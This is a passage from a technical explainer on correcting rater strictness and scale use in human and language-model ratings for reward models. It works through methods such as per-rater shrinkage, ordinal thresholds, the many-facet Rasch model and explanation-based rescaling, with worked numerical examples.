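Now suppose Eli gave the same scores to three different replies, all of them bad. His best reply would still get a 1, the same as Dana's best, even though hers was good. Standardization assumes that all raters saw replies with the same average quality and the same spread of quality. If a third rater scored three nearly identical replies 6, 6 and 7, the 7 would get a standardized score of 1.15, higher than the one for Dana's 9. If all three scores were 6, the formula would divide by zero.

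In *PEBS* (2026), Raj uses a reward model's score as a rough guide to how good each reply was. For each rater, the method fits a line:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

A strict rater has a low offset, and a rater who uses little of the scale has a shallow slope. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method moves it towards the average rater's line. The weight on the rater's own line is:

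weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose the average slope is 10, this rater's own slope is 16, and the variance between raters is 9. With few ratings, the error variance might be 27, so the weight on the rater's own slope is 0.25 and the corrected slope is 11.5. Nine times as many ratings would cut the error variance to about 3, raising the weight to 0.75 and the corrected slope to 14.5.

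Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, whose ratings run from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one line shared by everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with the weighted version, which is 8.6% lower than with the shared line. The weighted version needed about five ratings per person to do better than the shared line, while separate lines needed 20. The weighted version made predictions worse for 28% of people.

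Most of the improvement came from adjusting the offset, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. An offset correction helps even when the reward model's scores are scrambled, because people who gave low ratings before tend to give low ratings again. The correction improves the prediction whether those people are strict or their conversations keep producing worse replies.

The correction also can't change which of two replies the model predicts a rater will prefer, as long as that rater's slope is positive. It changes only the size of the difference. On MultiPref, where raters chose strength labels instead of scoring from 0 to 100, the correction reduced error by only 0.5%, although a formula had predicted 18%. Strength labels need a method that treats them as ordered categories.

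### Learning thresholds from strength labels

Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. It replaces hand-set margins with thresholds that the training procedure learns together with the reward model. In the version they recommend, called ordered logit, each verdict covers an interval of reward gaps. Here g is the first response's score minus the second's, and s is the Bradley-Terry formula:

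P(slightly better) = s(upper threshold − g) − s(lower threshold − g)

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 2 and 4, with the same numbers below zero for verdicts that favor the second response. At a gap of 1, the chance of "slightly better" is s(2 − 1) − s(0.5 − 1) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. The other verdicts work the same way:

| Verdict on the first response | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
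|---|---|---|
| Much better | 5% | 27% |
| Better | 22% | 46% |
| Slightly better | 35% | 19% |
| About the same | 20% | 5% |
| Slightly worse | 13% | 2% |
| Worse or much worse | 5% | 1% |

The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's verdict. For "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.25, halfway between the two thresholds, so training shrinks a larger gap much as a soft label would. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log s(g − 4), the same as the loss for a margin of 4. The method therefore treats the strongest verdict as a margin whose size is estimated from the data.

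When the thresholds and the rewards are learned together, training can lower the loss by scaling both up, even though nothing about the words has changed. For example, at a reward gap of 1.25, the model gives "slightly better" a 36% chance. Doubling every threshold and every reward raises that chance to 64%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99.9%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once the model has placed every training example in the right interval, it can keep lowering the loss this way forever.

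They prevent this with regularization, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. In their training curves, the outer thresholds grew steadily without the penalty. With a strong penalty, all the thresholds settled early. With a weaker one, they stayed level for long periods and then jumped, and the researchers avoided using models saved during the jumps. The final values depend partly on the penalty, so a learned threshold of 2 for "better" isn't a natural measure of what raters mean by the word.

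### Do learned thresholds predict better?

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether their model could predict the exact verdict on 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2. For comparison, they trained reward models with hand-set numbers, then fitted thresholds to those models after training.

| Training method | Exact verdict | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
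| Margins, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Thresholds learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |

Learning the thresholds during training clearly did best, but the alternatives were weak. Two of the three did worse than the 14% expected from picking one of the seven verdicts at random. The researchers fitted the post-training thresholds to pairs the reward models had already trained on, where the gaps were probably wider than on new pairs. Fitting them to new pairs would have been a fairer test. The best method also got 60.2% of verdicts exactly right on its own training data, twice its score on new pairs. It did better on HelpSteer3, with about 55% exactly right and 85% within one step on validation data.

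The reward model's mistakes also became smaller. On RewardBench, a model trained with binary labels scored the wrong response higher in 433 pairs, by an average of 3.83 points. With learned thresholds, the model made 282 such mistakes, by an average of 0.50 points. The drop in number is a real improvement, but the drop in size is harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the rewards small. Dividing every score from the first model by eight would have reduced its average mistake to about 0.48 points without correcting any mistakes.

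On public benchmarks, hand-set numbers often did as well. This table compares learned thresholds with whichever hand-set method scored highest in each case:

| Training data and model | RewardBench, learned | RewardBench, best hand-set | RM-Bench, learned | RM-Bench, best hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9% | 80.0% (weight) | 64.7% | 63.0% (weight) |
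| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft label) | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft label) | 67.6% | 67.3% (weight) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9% | 75.6% (weight) | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4% | 73.0% (weight) | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) |

Learned thresholds beat the best hand-set method in seven of the 12 comparisons. This is a hard test, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which hand-set method would do best. Averaged over the six RewardBench results, learned thresholds scored 78.5%, weights 76.8%, margins 75.4% and soft labels 73.8%. The main advantage of learned thresholds may be that the developer doesn't have to guess which set of numbers to use.

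### Shifted labels are not shifted raters

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested the effect of raters misusing the words by moving training labels one step up or down the scale. RewardBench scores changed little: they were 84.3% with no labels moved, 80.8% with 75% moved, and 84.6% with all moved. Moving more labels shouldn't improve the score, so part of this variation is probably chance. Most of the gaps in the table above are no larger than this variation.

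The test is meant to represent raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but a coin flip decided the direction for each label separately, so the simulated errors had no consistent direction and largely cancelled out. Moving a label one step also never turns a win into a loss, because the scale has a middle option between them.

Real raters differ in stable ways. In the earlier example, Ana said "much better" for any difference of 3 or more, while Ben said it only for differences of 9 or more. The ordinal model learns one set of thresholds for everybody, so its threshold for "much better" would fall somewhere between Ana's and Ben's and be wrong for both. A fairer test would give each simulated rater their own fixed threshold and check whether those who say "much better" more often have more influence.

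### Estimating each rater's strictness

The many-facet Rasch model, which education researchers developed for exams with several markers, gives each rater a separate strictness. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to ratings of hateful comments. For each answer on the scale, the model describes the odds that a rater picks it over the answer just below:

log(odds) = comment's score − question's difficulty − rater's strictness − threshold for that answer

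A strict rater here is one who needs more evidence before choosing the more hateful answer, and so flags fewer comments. Suppose a comment has a score of 2, the question has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between "agree" and "strongly agree" is 1. For a rater with a strictness of −0.5, subtracting the difficulty, threshold and strictness from the score gives 1, so the odds of "strongly agree" over "agree" are 2.7 to 1. For a rater with a strictness of 1, the result is −0.5 and the odds are 0.6 to 1.

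The model estimates all four quantities together from the whole dataset. Raters don't all have to see every comment, but there must be some overlap in what they rate. If Ana and Ben rate some of the same comments, and so do Ben and Carla, the model can compare Ana with Carla even if they have no comments in common.

In this model, thresholds can come out in the wrong order, which is a useful warning. Suppose the threshold is 1 for moving from "neutral" to "agree" and −1 for moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". When the rest of the formula is 0, "agree" is only 0.37 times as likely as "neutral", and "strongly agree" is 2.7 times as likely as "agree". "Agree" would not be the most likely answer for any comment. Coding the three answers as 3, 4 and 5 would then record a step that raters hardly use.

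Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. The thresholds between adjacent answers were in order for questions about sentiment and respect, but had no overall order for those about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement). High agreement therefore doesn't show that a scale's steps work as intended. Human ratings have this problem too, since the creators of the human dataset had already merged the five answers to these three questions into two.

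### Model raters and people

To compare models with people, Sachdeva and Boudol took 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotators, and fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings. All nine models were less strict than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 had a strictness of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had −1.27, a difference of 1.09, which makes Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be stricter.

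However, a single strictness value per model wasn't enough. The models were more likely than their overall strictness predicted to apply the general label "hate speech", and generally less likely to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. One comment used profanity while telling an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the model raters.

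Strictness also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine models had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful if it was about Muslims. Reversing the order of the questions made most models stricter, but the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. A correction that a developer estimates from one form and one kind of content may therefore be wrong for other forms or other content.

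### Using raters' explanations

Raters sometimes explain their answers, and an explanation can show that two people who chose different words noticed the same fault. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate how completely a model had answered a question about an article. The workers chose from "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" and "missing all", and explained their choices in writing.

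GPT-4 then used a rubric to turn each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100. The rubric deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one, or more than 50 if the answer contained less than half of the correct information. The prompt included the article and the worker's feedback but not the answer, so GPT-4 was less able to replace the worker's judgment with its own. A developer can also write or change the rubric after the ratings are collected.

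Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgments. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' average, in points:

| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 with explanations, no rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with explanations and rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
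| One value per label, averaged from the row above | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

The last row uses 100, 78.6, 50.9 and 0 for the four labels and ignores the explanations. It does almost as well as scoring each explanation separately, so most of the improvement came from finding better numbers for the words. The explanations did help rank answers within "missing minor", where the rank correlation with the experts was 0.45. For "missing major" it was only 0.20, but the experts also disagreed with each other there, with two experts' scores differing by 22 points on average.

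Rescaling barely changed how much the crowdworkers agreed, as the rank correlation between their ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.32. Wadhwa and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion.

### A distribution for each phrase

A developer correcting probability words can replace each one with a distribution instead of a single number. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) does this for phrases in radiology reports, using survey data on how radiologists interpret them. It represents each phrase with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The method picks the curve that has the same mean and variance as the survey answers:

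a + b = mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1, and a = mean × (a + b)

If radiologists put "likely" at 70% on average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the matching beta distribution has a + b = 0.21 / 0.01 − 1 = 20, so a is 14 and b is 6. If they put "possibly" at 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, a is 2 and b is 3, which gives a much wider curve for the vaguer word.

The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used words such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used words such as "likely". The pattern varied between individuals and between medical conditions, so a single correction for all radiologists would be wrong for many of them. Any correction would also be coarse, because a radiologist has only a few phrases to choose from.

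As with VOCAL, correcting the phrases requires known outcomes, which strength labels usually lack.

### Strict rater or worse replies?

Suppose Ana's ratings average 4 out of 5 and Ben's average 3, and they rated different replies. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Quality of Ana's replies | Quality of Ben's replies | Ben's strictness | Ben's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
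| Ben is strict | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben saw worse replies | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

More ratings of the same kind won't separate Ben's strictness from the quality of the replies he rated. Each rating is a reply's quality minus the rater's strictness, so adding 1 to Ben's strictness and to the quality of every reply he rated leaves all the ratings unchanged. A Rasch model fitted to these ratings could separate the two only by adding an assumption.

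A developer can find out whether one rater is stricter or was given worse replies by having both raters judge some of the same replies, or by comparing their ratings with an outside outcome. Assigning replies at random also helps, because large random batches should be about equally good on average. Asking a rater to judge the same replies again shows how consistent the rater is, but not how strict, because a consistently strict rater will be just as strict the second time.

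Comparing two replies cancels out a rater's overall strictness, but Khorasani and colleagues explain that the results determine only the reward gap between the replies divided by the amount of noise in people's choices. If raters prefer one reply 73% of the time, the gap could be 1 with a noise level of 1, or 3 with a noise level of 3.

Known margins can sometimes be used to separate the gap from the noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the model's score for each comparison is already known. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. The first two margins add up to the third, so many noise levels remain possible. If the third margin were 3, only one noise level would fit. A single pair of responses is never enough to determine the noise level, and most prompts in their training data had only one pair.

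### How much shared material helps

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models each scored the same 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Because every model scored every essay, their strictness can be compared directly. Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The correlations between the models' scores and the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only correlations would have missed this 219-point range in strictness.

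Sunkavalli then used a few human-scored essays to estimate each model's average offset and subtracted it from that model's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten of these essays and to 160 with 100. Also adjusting the spread of each model's scores lowered it to 154. A large error remained because the models also disagreed with people about individual essays.

The effect on pass/fail decisions at a pass mark of 600 was larger. Before correction, the strictest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human graders' decisions as correct. Correction with 100 shared essays cut that to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the essays wrong.

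Subtracting one number also assumes that a rater is equally strict with good and bad work. The models were harsher on better essays in two of four sets of American essays, and harsher on worse essays in another. A developer needs shared essays from the whole range of quality to detect such differences.

Corrections for model raters can also go out of date. When Sunkavalli switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points, which could look like a sudden decline in students' writing. Rescoring 20 shared essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100.
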